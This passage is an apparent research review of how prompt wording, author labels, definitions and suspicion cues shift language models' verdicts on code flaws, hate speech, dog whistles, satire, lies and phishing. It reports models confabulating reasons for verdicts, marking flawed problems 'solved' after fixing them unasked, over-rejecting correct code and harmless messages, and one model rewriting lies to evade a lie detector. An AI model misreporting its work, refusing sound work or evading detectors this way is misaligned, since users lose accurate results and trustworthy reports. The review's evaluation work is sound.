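The researchers also told the models that an automated security analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6's hit rate was 28 points higher with the "VULNERABLE" label than with the "SAFE" label, and its false alarm rate was 32 points higher. GPT 5.2 again went the other way, with both rates about ten points lower under the "VULNERABLE" label. Mistral Small 3 also went against the explicit label, but it followed a milder statement that the code had passed or failed its checks. Developers who add such information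 to a prompt can't assume that all models will react in the same direction.

Following such a statement isn't obviously a mistake, since a scanner's warning is ordinarily some evidence of a flaw. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a sensible use of the warning would not increase false alarms, because closer inspection of harmless code would find nothing. That argument is incomplete, because a judge who trusted the scanner would reasonably require less further evidence before reporting a flaw. The same warning accompanied harmless and flawed code, so such a judge would report flaws more often in both. The reasons the models gave are better evidence that something went wrong.

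### Invented flaws

GPT 5.2 called nine flawed functions vulnerable when the author was the security engineer, but safe when the author was the new graduate and with the neutral request. The "vulnerable" verdicts counted as hits because the functions were flawed, but only two of the nine explanations identified the actual flaw. Two more were partly right, and five were clearly wrong.

In one of the nine, the program assumed that certain names in a file were unique and crashed if two matched. Given the neutral request, GPT 5.2 called the function safe and explained that it used pointers (references to locations in memory) to "stable elements". When the security engineer was the author, the model reported a "potential dangling pointer", meaning a reference to memory that the program no longer holds. No such problem existed, and the explanation did not mention the duplicate names.

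Here the model reached a correct verdict but confabulated the reason. Anyone who read only the verdicts would conclude that the statement about the author had helped the model find nine more vulnerabilities, but in most of these cases a programmer who followed the explanation would have looked in the wrong place. The changes came from the statement about the author, not from a request to look for violations, and nine cases from one model cannot establish a rate. The ten-word limit may also have made it harder to give accurate explanations. Shahriar and colleagues say that all eight models sometimes named the wrong flaw in this way, but give counts only for GPT 5.2.

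*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how models use reports from code scanners, cites work that found fabricated or unverifiable reasoning behind many correct vulnerability verdicts. It also cites a study of "code smells" (signs of poor design) in which models adopted false premises from the prompt unless asked to reason from the evidence first.

Such reasons are less common when models are good at the task. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The test had 114 pairs, each with a correct design and a faulty one. When a model correctly flagged a faulty design, it named the real defect 94% of the time. Llama 3.3 was an exception. It flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them, and it also rejected 41% of the correct designs.

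Mahmud's prompt asked models only to judge the supplied design, without telling them to look for faults. The 12 models together still rejected correct designs 325 times, while missing only 59 faulty ones. Some objected that a design broke requirements its specification did not contain, such as rules about timing or coding style. The false rejection rate ranged from 2% to 59% depending on the model, so the choice of model can matter more than any change in wording. A high false rejection rate is therefore not in itself evidence that the instruction caused it.

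### Flaws that require reasoning

The wordings affected some types of flaw more than others. Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common types into two groups. Flaws in the first group, such as writing past the end of allotted memory, have recognizable signs that are visible in the code itself. Finding flaws in the second group requires following values through the function, for example to check whether a number could be zero when the program divides by it.

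Asking models to look for violations instead of compliance raised the hit rate by 23 points for flaws that require reasoning and by 18 points for flaws with surface signs. The second gain was smaller partly because there was less room for improvement. With the neutral request, four of the models already caught 91% of the flaws with surface signs, compared with 79% of those that require reasoning.

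The contrast was stronger for statements about the author, which changed the hit rate by an average of 17 points for flaws that require reasoning and nine points for the rest. The researchers think that code with a flaw that requires reasoning looks mostly correct, which leaves the model close to undecided, so a small influence from the context can change its verdict. The reminder about delays, however, reduced reports of both kinds of flaw almost equally.

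These figures cover only hits, so they don't show that the models reasoned better about the harder flaws. Hits and false alarms generally rise and fall together, which suggests that the models didn't. If the explanation about undecided cases is right, it probably applies to messages too. Readers have to infer a veiled insult from tone and context because it lacks the surface signs of an open one, so the instruction's wording should affect verdicts on veiled insults more.

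### When models can do the task

Other experiments on code use tests that are much easier for models. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short programs with a description of what each should do. One prompt asked only whether the program met the description. A longer one also told the model to explain any "no" and then correct the code. Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompt can bias models towards excessive fault-finding, although it doesn't directly tell them to look for faults.

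Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, calculated that the longer prompt had raised the average false rejection rate in that study from 42% to 61%, while the rate of missed bugs fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. Farrag then repeated the experiment with six models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked whether the programs labelled correct really were.

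In the repeat, the longer prompt raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%, while missed bugs fell from 1.0% to 0.8%. All six models rejected more correct programs, by 2.6 to 8.3 points. Unlike in the vulnerability study, the models distinguished correct from buggy programs very well with either prompt (d' was about 3.5). With the shorter prompt, they had already caught 99% of the bugs, so hits could barely rise, and nearly all the additional reports were false.

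Some of those reports were right. When Farrag re-examined the disputed programs, 79 that had passed the first check of their labels failed on legitimate inputs. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% with the short prompt and 5.9% with the long one, an increase less than half as large as before the correction. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the search for hidden defects concentrated on programs that a model had rejected. Some of the functions counted as harmless in the vulnerability study could also contain real flaws, which would make its reported false alarm rates too high.

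Even a small increase in false rejections can matter when bugs are rare. If ten of every 100 programs had a bug, the longer prompt would add about two false rejections at the corrected rates, and roughly a third of all its rejections would be of correct code. Acting on false rejections can also damage code. Of 121 proposed corrections to programs that still appeared correct, 35 broke the program or would not run.

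The longer prompt did produce useful explanations. When the models rejected a program with a planted bug, their explanation identified that bug 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models. The increase in false rejections was smaller in the two stronger models that Farrag tested separately. It was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Adding only an instruction to check

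Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, came closer to testing a detection instruction on its own, with newer models. They wrote pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid and an impossible version. In one pair, a beam rests on a surface that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The loads lift one end of the beam, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading of downward movement at that end. A model should solve the valid problem and reject the impossible one, so rejecting a valid problem is a false alarm.

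Five Anthropic models each received nine pairs of problems, each pair with a valid and an impossible version. When asked only to solve the problem, the models rejected 18 of the 45 impossible versions. When the prompt also told them to check for contradictory, missing or impossible data and not to solve a flawed problem, they rejected 43. They rejected none of the 45 valid versions under either prompt.

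The instruction apparently increased detections without causing false alarms, although the test was small and the runs with the instruction took place about a day and a half after the others. Some models also varied considerably between runs of the same prompt. With the ordinary request, Claude Opus 5 rejected three, six and then nine of the nine impossible problems. But the instruction raised the combined number of impossible problems rejected by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from one of 18 to 16 of 18, which is hard to attribute to chance. The absence of false alarms is less certain, since a true rate of a few per cent could easily produce none in 45 attempts.

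Part of the gain probably came from models reporting flaws they had already noticed. In a larger set of 30 pairs, three recent models together failed to reject 12 impossible problems when given the ordinary request. According to AI raters, all 12 answers mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model then solved a corrected version and marked the original as "solved". An instruction to reject flawed problems can prevent this without making the model more likely to reject valid ones.

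False alarms did increase when the prompt also changed the answer form. Along with the instruction to check, this version let the model mark a problem as "flawed" and asked it to name the defect type. Across 14 models, rejections of the nine impossible problems rose from 82 to 118 out of 126, and rejections of the valid ones rose from 5 to 16. Five models that had previously rejected no valid problems now rejected one to three each.

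Yang and Wang used the same warning with 13 models on 20 pairs of more standard problems. Rejections of impossible problems rose from 143 to 239 out of 260, while false alarms rose from none to 12. Eight of these came from one model, gpt-oss-120b. Hits increased far more than false alarms in both sets of problems, whereas in the vulnerability study the two increased about equally.

The difference probably reflects how conclusive the evidence was. A model that can calculate how the beam moves can show that the gauge reading contradicts the other data, but it can't do a similar calculation to check whether there is resentment behind the word "finally".

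## Do models read hostility into harmless messages?

To decide whether a remark is hostile, a model has to rely on the words, the subject and what it knows about the situation. Researchers have mostly tested this on hate speech, meaning hostility towards people because of their race, religion, sex or a similar characteristic. Most studies ask a model the same detection question about many texts, so they show how often models report hostility that human readers did not find, but not how much the question contributed. A few also vary the form of the question or add a definition.

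### Implicit hate speech

Implicit hate speech expresses hostility through irony, stereotypes or coded terms instead of slurs and threats. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three older models (LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5) on three datasets that mix such posts with harmless ones. They used five kinds of prompt to ask whether a post was hateful. The model had to answer yes or no, choose between two options, fill the blank in "It is a ___ statement" with "hateful" or "neutral", answer and explain, or answer and name the target.

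For each combination, they compared recall with precision. Recall is higher than precision whenever a model flags more texts than are really hateful, so the gap between them is a sign of over-flagging, though it isn't a false alarm rate.

LLaMA-2 and Mixtral over-flagged on two of the three collections, and GPT-3.5 did not. The form of the question also mattered. With the fill-in-the-blank form, LLaMA-2's recall exceeded its precision by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the collection. When the model also had to name the target, the gap was 24 points on one collection and 14 on another. When it had to explain its answer, recall and precision were roughly equal on all three. But Mixtral had gaps of 20 to 50 points on one collection with every form. No form was best for every model.

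Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the subject matter. Many of the harmless posts in the two problematic collections mention sensitive groups or topics, while those in the third are more straightforward. The prompts may also have contributed, because each contained six labelled examples, half of them hateful, which could have suggested that hate was common.

### Later models and clearer sentences

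More recent models over-flag much less, at least on short, clear sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent Chinese models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 such sentences built to evaluate hate speech detectors. Of these sentences, 1,165 are not hateful. For each model, the average of the share of hateful sentences it flagged and the share of non-hateful sentences it passed was at least 95.3%, so none can have flagged more than about 9% of the non-hateful sentences.

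All four models gave the wrong answer on 26 sentences. Of these, 24 abused an individual or a target that HateCheck doesn't count as a protected group, as in "You are human garbage." Calling that hate speech is a false alarm by HateCheck's definition, but the sentence is plainly hostile, and a model told to look for hostility would be right to report it. False alarm rates from hate speech tests therefore overstate how often models report hostility where there is none.

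Other errors were real misreadings. One of the four models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Its explanations described the words as a quotation but still condemned them.

Most moderation systems give openly friendly sentences low hate scores. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates, including 318,750 positive ones, such as sentences saying that all members of some group "are great people". The figures the paper reports as false positive rates for these sentences are average hate scores between 0 and 1, not the share of sentences flagged. For positive sentences without slurs, the average was below 0.02 in most systems and about 0.1 in two, Mistral's moderation service and Google's Perspective. Mistral's service scored praise of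 Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. It is debatable whether such praise is harmless, so the high score isn't clearly an error.

Perspective, a fixed classifier that takes no instructions, can still read hostility into many harmless texts. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), it correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. One harmless text that detectors flagged in this test began "Gay people are awesome". Perspective's errors must come from its training, since it had no prompt.

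Fasching and Lelkes also tested ten prompts on the language models, using 1,000 potentially harmful sentences. The prompts differed in length, definition and rating scale, but each model's verdicts barely changed. This is some evidence that wording matters little, but only in a narrow case, because all the prompts asked for a hate speech rating and the hateful templates make blunt claims, such as that a group "are criminals". When a model gives a verdict with high confidence, that verdict is hard to change by rewording the prompt, as the experiment on security flaws also suggested.

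### Suspicious topics

Real comments are often short and give little context, which leaves more room for interpretation. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the comment "Yes you are." toxic. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied comments like this one that people had judged harmless. All 11 models in the study flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive words, but about half of GPT-4o's false alarms contained none. Larger models generally raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones from the same group.

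When the researchers asked models why they had flagged a harmless comment, the answers were generic and seldom mentioned anything in it. They therefore tried an indirect method. They took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged and asked the same model to imagine who had written each one and in what situation. They then measured how close in meaning the comment and the imagined scenario were to various topics:

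gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment)

amplification = share of comments with a positive gap − share with a negative gap

A high amplification score means that the scenarios the model imagines tend to involve the topic more than the comment does. Some topics might appear in any imagined scenario, so the researchers repeated the procedure with comments the model had correctly judged harmless and subtracted one score from the other.

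False alarms were most closely associated with debate, conspiracy and politics, and had little association with race. Of the three models tested this way, GPT-4 Turbo raised the fewest false alarms overall, but its false alarms had the strongest associations with political topics.

An imagined political quarrel, like the missed deadlines in the "Thanks for finally sending this" example, supplies a hostile background that the words do not mention. But the models invented these scenarios in a separate step, because the researchers asked for them. The study doesn't show that the models imagine anything similar while judging a comment, or that the association causes the false alarm.

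Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, came closer to testing a cause by comparing verdicts with and without an added interpretation. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background notes on tweets, including any implicit meanings, and gave the notes to a small trained classifier along with the tweets. The notes improved the classifier's results overall, but also led it to flag 187 harmless tweets it had passed without them and to miss 158 hateful ones it had caught.

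One of the 187 tweets read "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Groypers are a far-right movement, and the writer was warning people against joining. The notes explained the movement's hateful ideas at length, and the classifier flagged the tweet. Brook and Markov suggest that asking a model to relate background to hate speech may lead it to invent a hateful context. But their own prompt avoided the subject of hate speech, so the 187 errors show the effect of the added notes, not of a detection instruction.

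Real context can instead make posts seem less abusive. Brook and Markov cite a study in which annotators labelled 18% of posts abusive when they saw the posts alone and 10% when they could also read the surrounding conversation.

### Adding a definition

Adding a definition to a detection instruction changes what the model is told to look for. In the simplest test of this, a bachelor's thesis titled *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave two small, older models the HateCheck sentences with seven definitions of hate speech and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows four of the definitions.

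| Definition in the prompt | Llama 3 8B: hit rate | Llama 3 8B: false alarm rate | Qwen 2.5 7B: hit rate | Qwen 2.5 7B: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 43% | 95% | 31% |
| Restrictive | 93% | 36% | 93% | 23% |
| Modelled on Reddit's policy | 94% | 32% | 97% | 28% |
| Modelled on Croatian criminal law | 98% | 47% | 82% | 21% |

Llama and Qwen both raised far more false alarms than the recent models Wang and Song tested on the same sentences. Their false alarm rates varied considerably with the definition, but not predictably. Of the seven definitions, the Croatian one, which concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, gave Llama its highest rate and Qwen its lowest.

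Across the seven definitions, Llama's criterion (c), calculated here from the thesis's counts, ranged from −0.98 to −0.56, while its sensitivity (d') stayed between 1.8 and 2.1. The definition therefore mainly changed how readily Llama reported hate. Qwen's sensitivity varied more, from 1.7 to 2.4. Qwen caught more hate and raised fewer false alarms with the Reddit definition than with the basic one, so a well-chosen definition can improve a model's accuracy.

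Some of the errors may come from models correctly following the definition they were given. Dragomir used the same answer key for every definition, so a model that strictly applied the Croatian definition would not flag a contemptuous remark that incited nobody, and this would be scored as a miss. That may account for part of Qwen's low hit rate. It cannot explain Llama's extra false alarms, because a narrower definition gives a model less reason to flag harmless sentences.

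Llama flagged fewer sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it when the definition mentioned context, but it still flagged most of them. It flagged 97% with the basic definition, 78% with the restrictive definition, which excludes references to hate speech and criticism of it, and 66% with the Reddit definition.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts that asked GPT-4o and a small Llama model whether short reports described an antisemitic event. One prompt only named the possible categories, such as bullying or vandalism. The other defined antisemitism and described each category. Two collections of reports contained only real antisemitic incidents. For harmless cases, the researchers had GPT-4o write reports of ordinary events in Jewish life, such as a Passover seder or a folk dance class.

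When the prompt included definitions, Llama's false alarm rate on the harmless events rose from 1.6% to 13.4%. Its hit rate was already above 98% on both collections and rose by 0.2 points at most. GPT-4o raised no false alarms with either prompt, but the definitions lowered its hit rate on one of the two collections from 97.6% to 90.8%. Neither model's hit rate usefully improved, but the definitions did help GPT-4o sort incidents of hostile rhetoric into more specific types, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 56% to 67%.

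Three of the study's prompts told the models to assume that the event was antisemitic and asked only what kind it was. The question "Where is the insult?" similarly assumes that there is one. On one collection, assuming antisemitism was alone enough to raise Llama's F1 score for sorting incidents into two broad categories from 32% to 73%, though it did not help on the other. Every report in both collections did describe an antisemitic event, and Halevy and colleagues did not use these prompts with the folk dance classes, so their results can't show what a model does when the assumption is false.

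GPT-4o raised no false alarms on invented reports of harmless events, but it did on real news. The researchers used it, with definitions, on 224 student newspaper articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Experts had found that 19 of these described an antisemitic incident. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o flagged 37 articles, 10 correctly and 27 wrongly, which is a false alarm rate of 13%. It also missed nine of the 19 real cases. Real reporting on these subjects is probably much harder to judge than an invented report of a seder, so the invented reports are a weak test. The researchers did not run the articles without definitions, so the definitions may not have caused the errors.

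Many governments use the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism, which is controversial mainly because of its examples about Israel. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested the definition's effect on eight open models with 8,555 posts, 1,524 of them antisemitic. Adding the definition left most models' F1 scores unchanged or slightly lower. Adding IHRA's examples as well improved most models' scores, but two models did worse. Two others, from Google's Gemma family, had high recall but low precision even without the definition, meaning they caught most of the antisemitic posts but also wrongly flagged many others.

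A longer, five-step prompt improved all the models' performance. One step told them to identify hidden tones such as sarcasm, criticism and coded language, and F1 scores fell when the researchers removed it. Removing the step that told models to apply the IHRA definition may have helped most of them.

The result favours detection instructions, with two reservations. First, the step about hidden tones also told models to look for quotations and news reporting, and the next step asked whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, so the models were looking for innocent explanations as well as hostile ones. Second, F1 combines precision and recall into a single figure, so it can rise even when false alarms increase.

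Some of the errors that all eight models made had little to do with tone. The models flagged a post in which a typo had turned "likes" into an anti-Jewish slur, and another about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose first name resembles the same slur.

### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most people but has a second, usually hostile meaning for some listeners. "Soy" normally refers to a bean product, but people in some online circles use it to mock liberal men as weak and effeminate. Speakers can deny that they intended the second meaning, and most uses of the word are innocent, so a model has to tell the coded use from the plain one.

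In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) first tested whether models could find dog whistles unaided. Their prompt defined "dog whistle", asked whether a sentence contained one, and told the model to identify it if so. Of the 100 sentences, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a dog whistle term innocently and 25 had no such term. The rates in this table are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores.

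| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% |
| Mixtral | 52% | 16% |

All four models did better than a group of online workers, who were right about two-thirds of the time. But the models often failed to identify the dog whistle even when their verdict was correct. GPT-4 gave the right verdict for 85% of the sentences, but its accuracy fell to 60% when it also had to pick out the dog whistle. Models sometimes pointed to language that was provocative but not coded, so the verdict was correct but the reason was confabulated.

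The researchers then made the task easier by giving the model one term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences that used it, and asking which uses were coded. They also repeated the question several times and kept only the consistent answers. GPT-4's precision reached 96%, though recall fell somewhat. Telling a model which hidden meaning to look for, and giving it ordinary uses of the term for comparison, seems to work better than asking whether anything is hidden.

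The researchers used this method to collect 16,550 coded examples from Reddit and speeches in Congress. When they checked 400 by hand, precision was 85%, or 89% if they counted coded meanings that were missing from their glossary. Most of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In one, a member of Congress warned that the campaign against terrorism might become a war against Islam.

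These models are old, but newer ones still differ in how readily they report coded language. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on Chinese online reviews whose writers disguise complaints with phrases like the one in the title. The prompt defined coded language and gave examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but had lower precision, while DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced finding coded reviews with precision.

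### Satire and small slights

Satire also requires a reader to look past the literal meaning, and some models find it in most ordinary sentences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested models on sentences that mix languages. Gemma 3 27B labelled 92% of the non-satirical sentences as satirical, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 mini and 41% for the newer Gemma 4 31B. Asking the Gemma models to reason step by step lowered the rate by about five percentage points for Gemma 3 and raised it by about the same amount for Gemma 4.

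Training on labelled examples worked much better. It cut Gemma 3's false alarm rate to 26%, though the hit rate also fell, from 99% to 79%. Gemma 4's false alarm rate fell to 22%, and its hit rate fell by less than three percentage points. Sensitivity (d'), which measures how well a model tells hostile messages from harmless ones, rose from 0.9 to 1.4 in Gemma 3 and from 1.1 to 1.5 in Gemma 4, so the training did more than make the models flag fewer messages.

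Microaggressions are closer to the case of the irritated colleague. They are everyday slights that convey a hostile or demeaning attitude towards members of a marginalized group, often in mild words. To detect them, *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025) combined a language model with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The combined method had 82% precision and 82% recall, better than every method it was compared with.

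Those figures and the method's 81% accuracy imply that about half of the test statements were microaggressions and that the method flagged about 20% of the harmless ones. At the 2% base rate of the earlier mailbox example, the method's precision would fall to about 8%.

### Hostility that models miss

Models also overlook hostility, especially when it is politely worded or looks like a personal opinion. In Wang and Song's study, one of the four models, Hy4 Preview, classified the sentence "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate political commentary, although it is labeled hateful in HateCheck.

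Hate scores for compliments that contain a slur differ widely between systems. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that called a group "great people" but used a slur for the group's name. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average hate scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while those from OpenAI's moderation service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude gave more weight to the slur, and OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly sentence around it.

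Wang and Song found a more systematic gap by changing only the group that a sentence named. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The explanations changed along with the verdicts. Hy4 called a sentence expressing disdain for "these trans people" hate speech against a protected group, but called the same sentence about "these women" strong personal dislike. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 sentence patterns where it had missed hostility to women.

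Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women shrank slightly in both models, but the change could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hostility towards immigrants once it was added. Its excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of the new misses, the reason given in Hy4's output was that the definition did not list immigrants.

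## Does suspicion help a model catch real lies and hidden intentions?

A detection instruction could be worth its false alarms if a model would otherwise miss most of what is hidden, and models often do miss most lies. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgements of honesty from people and early chat models. People judged 59% to 64% of the statements true, and the models judged 67% to 99% true. When nobody asked GPT-4 about honesty, it did not suspect deception.

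This tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true is called truth bias. In a test where half the statements are lies, a judge that calls more than half of them true has a truth bias, and one that calls more than half false has a lie bias. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This assumption is usually right because most people are honest most of the time. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes truth bias, which is belief by default, from sycophancy, which is agreement with the user.

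Liars can exploit a tendency to believe statements by default. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrote lies to get them past an automated lie detector and succeeded with 90.6% of them, compared with 52.7% for human rewriters. The proposed explanation is that a rewrite only has to remove whatever would cause suspicion, and the detector then believes the statement by default.

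### Raising the possibility of a lie

If models judge text truthful by default, a hint of suspicion might correct this. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested this with 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented. One prompt asked whether the writer was "lying or telling the truth". Another began by saying the text "might be deceptive or truthful". The table shows how often six models called a review deceptive. Most of these rates were calculated for this report from the published accuracy and truth bias, so they may be off by a percentage point.

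| Model | Hit rate, plain question | False alarm rate, plain question | Hit rate, deception raised | False alarm rate, deception raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 25% | 75% | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 5% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 80% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 8% | 43% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 36% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 1% | 12% | 2% |

When the prompt raised the possibility of deception, all six models caught more lies but also doubted more honest reviews. Their average accuracy was 60% with either prompt, but the effect varied widely between models. o3 caught 16 more of the 100 fake reviews with about one more false alarm, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from trusting most genuine reviews to rejecting most of them.

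o3's gain may not be dependable. A third prompt, which said that half of the reviews were deceptive, also raised the possibility of lying, but o3's hit rate with it was only 60%. The comparison is also a mild one, since even the plain question mentions lying. All of these models are now old, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews were probably in their training data.

The third prompt, which said that half of the statements were lies, had a much larger effect on the models that Markowitz and Hancock tested. According to Barkett and colleagues' breakdown of those earlier results, the models caught 1% of lies when asked a neutral question, 5% when the prompt raised the possibility of deception, and 45% with the third prompt. The share of true statements they called lies rose from 0.25% to 1.25% and then to 22%. These rates give a sensitivity (d') between 0.5 and 0.65 for all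 three prompts, while the criterion (c) falls from 2.6 to 0.5. The models' ability to tell lies from truths was weak under every prompt, and the hint mainly made them more likely to call a statement a lie.

### Interrogations and talk about friends

A model can also become suspicious because of the situation it is judging. *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing various personas, judged recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.5% of the time. When interrogators questioned people about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

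*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University news report, gives figures for one of the studies that found a lie bias. The model was right about 85.8% of the lies, which would make it look like an excellent detector if only lies were counted. But it was right about only 19.5% of the truths, and its d', which measures how well it distinguished lies from truths, was only about 0.2.

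These results do not isolate the effect of an instruction, because the studies varied the subject and length of the recordings, the share of liars, the persona, and whether the model had video as well as sound. An interrogation contains an accusation and a denial, and either could have made the model more likely to judge that someone was lying. Markowitz and Levine describe a "strong guilt bias" when people denied wrongdoing.

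Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than chance on another set of interviews, which people had judged correctly more than 70% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the researchers made the share of liars closer to that in ordinary life. A bias toward judging people to be lying lowers accuracy most when nearly everyone is honest. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so its exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

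### Reasoning about signs of lying

Asking a model to think more carefully could make it suspicious for better reasons. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested this on arguments whose writers had reported what they believed. In the later versions of the collection, each person argued for a belief they held and for its opposite. Someone who believes that camels store water in their humps is being honest when they argue for that false claim and deceptive when they argue for the true one, that the humps store fat.

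The researchers told the models to judge whether each argument's writer meant to deceive, and to give this more weight than factual accuracy. With a simple prompt, all four models tested showed a truth bias, calling most of the arguments truthful. When the researchers told smaller models to reason step by step, the bias reversed and the models called more arguments deceptive. The reversal was strongest in Mistral-7B. The larger models GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed a truth bias with every type of prompt, and step-by-step reasoning mostly did not produce a lie bias in them.

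The models were poor at detecting deception whichever bias they had. The smaller models' best F1 scores on these arguments were between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is about chance. One step-by-step prompt produced a score of 0.73, largely because the model called every argument deceptive. The experiment shows that reasoning can reverse a model's bias, but it can't isolate the effect of a suspicious instruction because all the prompts asked about deception.

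The arguments may have contained almost no evidence of lying, in which case no instruction could have helped the models find it. Velutharambath and colleagues checked the arguments for features that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns, and found no significant correlation with deception. Models they trained on labelled examples also did little better than chance on these arguments, although the same methods worked well on some other collections. The researchers suggest that writing a persuasive argument may hide the usual signs of lying, but caution that lies with serious consequences may be different.

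A suspicious model may then treat honest mistakes as lies. Mistral-7B did this even though its prompt included a warning that writers could hold false beliefs. When it wrongly labeled an honest writer as deceptive, its most common reason was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025), models also took vagueness, hesitation and filler words such as "um" as signs of lying. In recordings of people describing someone they liked or disliked, Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 verdicts. It judged the speaker to be lying in all 16, but 11 of the speakers were telling the truth. One of these truthful speakers had said that he and his friends stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason", without giving the reason. People often talk like this when they are upset or assume that the listener understands.

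Vagueness was a more useful sign of lying in courtroom testimony, where 11 of Llama's 14 accusations against vague speakers were correct. Witnesses normally give details of times and places, so a lack of detail may mean more there. Llama may not have based these verdicts on vagueness, but Miah and colleagues show that a plausible sign of lying can be mostly right in one setting and mostly wrong in another.

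### Phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Testers can establish this hidden intention in advance, and the emails often contain evidence of it, such as a suspicious address. Two early experiments suggested that suspicion helps models detect this intention. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Claude recognized one of four GPT-written phishing emails when asked what the email's intention was, and all four when asked how likely the email was to be suspicious.

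*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested the same idea with five models and 20 emails, five of them legitimate. When asked about suspicion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones, but Mistral Large flagged many legitimate emails. In a larger test, Claude caught about 97% of phishing emails and again raised no false alarms. But that test had only 18 legitimate emails, so Claude's true false alarm rate could have been above 10%.

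*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. A language model wrote the text of the emails, and the phishing emails contained real malicious links. The tested models had to decide whether to follow or block the links in each email, and Litvak changed only the system prompt. The table shows averages across the models for four of the prompts.

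| System prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal task instruction | 57% | 23% |
| Put security first | 93% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 70% | 30% |
| Put efficiency first | 45% | 26% |

Compared with the minimal instruction, the security prompt raised the hit rate by 36 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 34. It prevented most of the harm from phishing but also blocked more than half of the legitimate mail. The efficiency prompt, which described an executive assistant concerned mainly with avoiding delays, missed more phishing than the minimal instruction and also blocked more legitimate mail.

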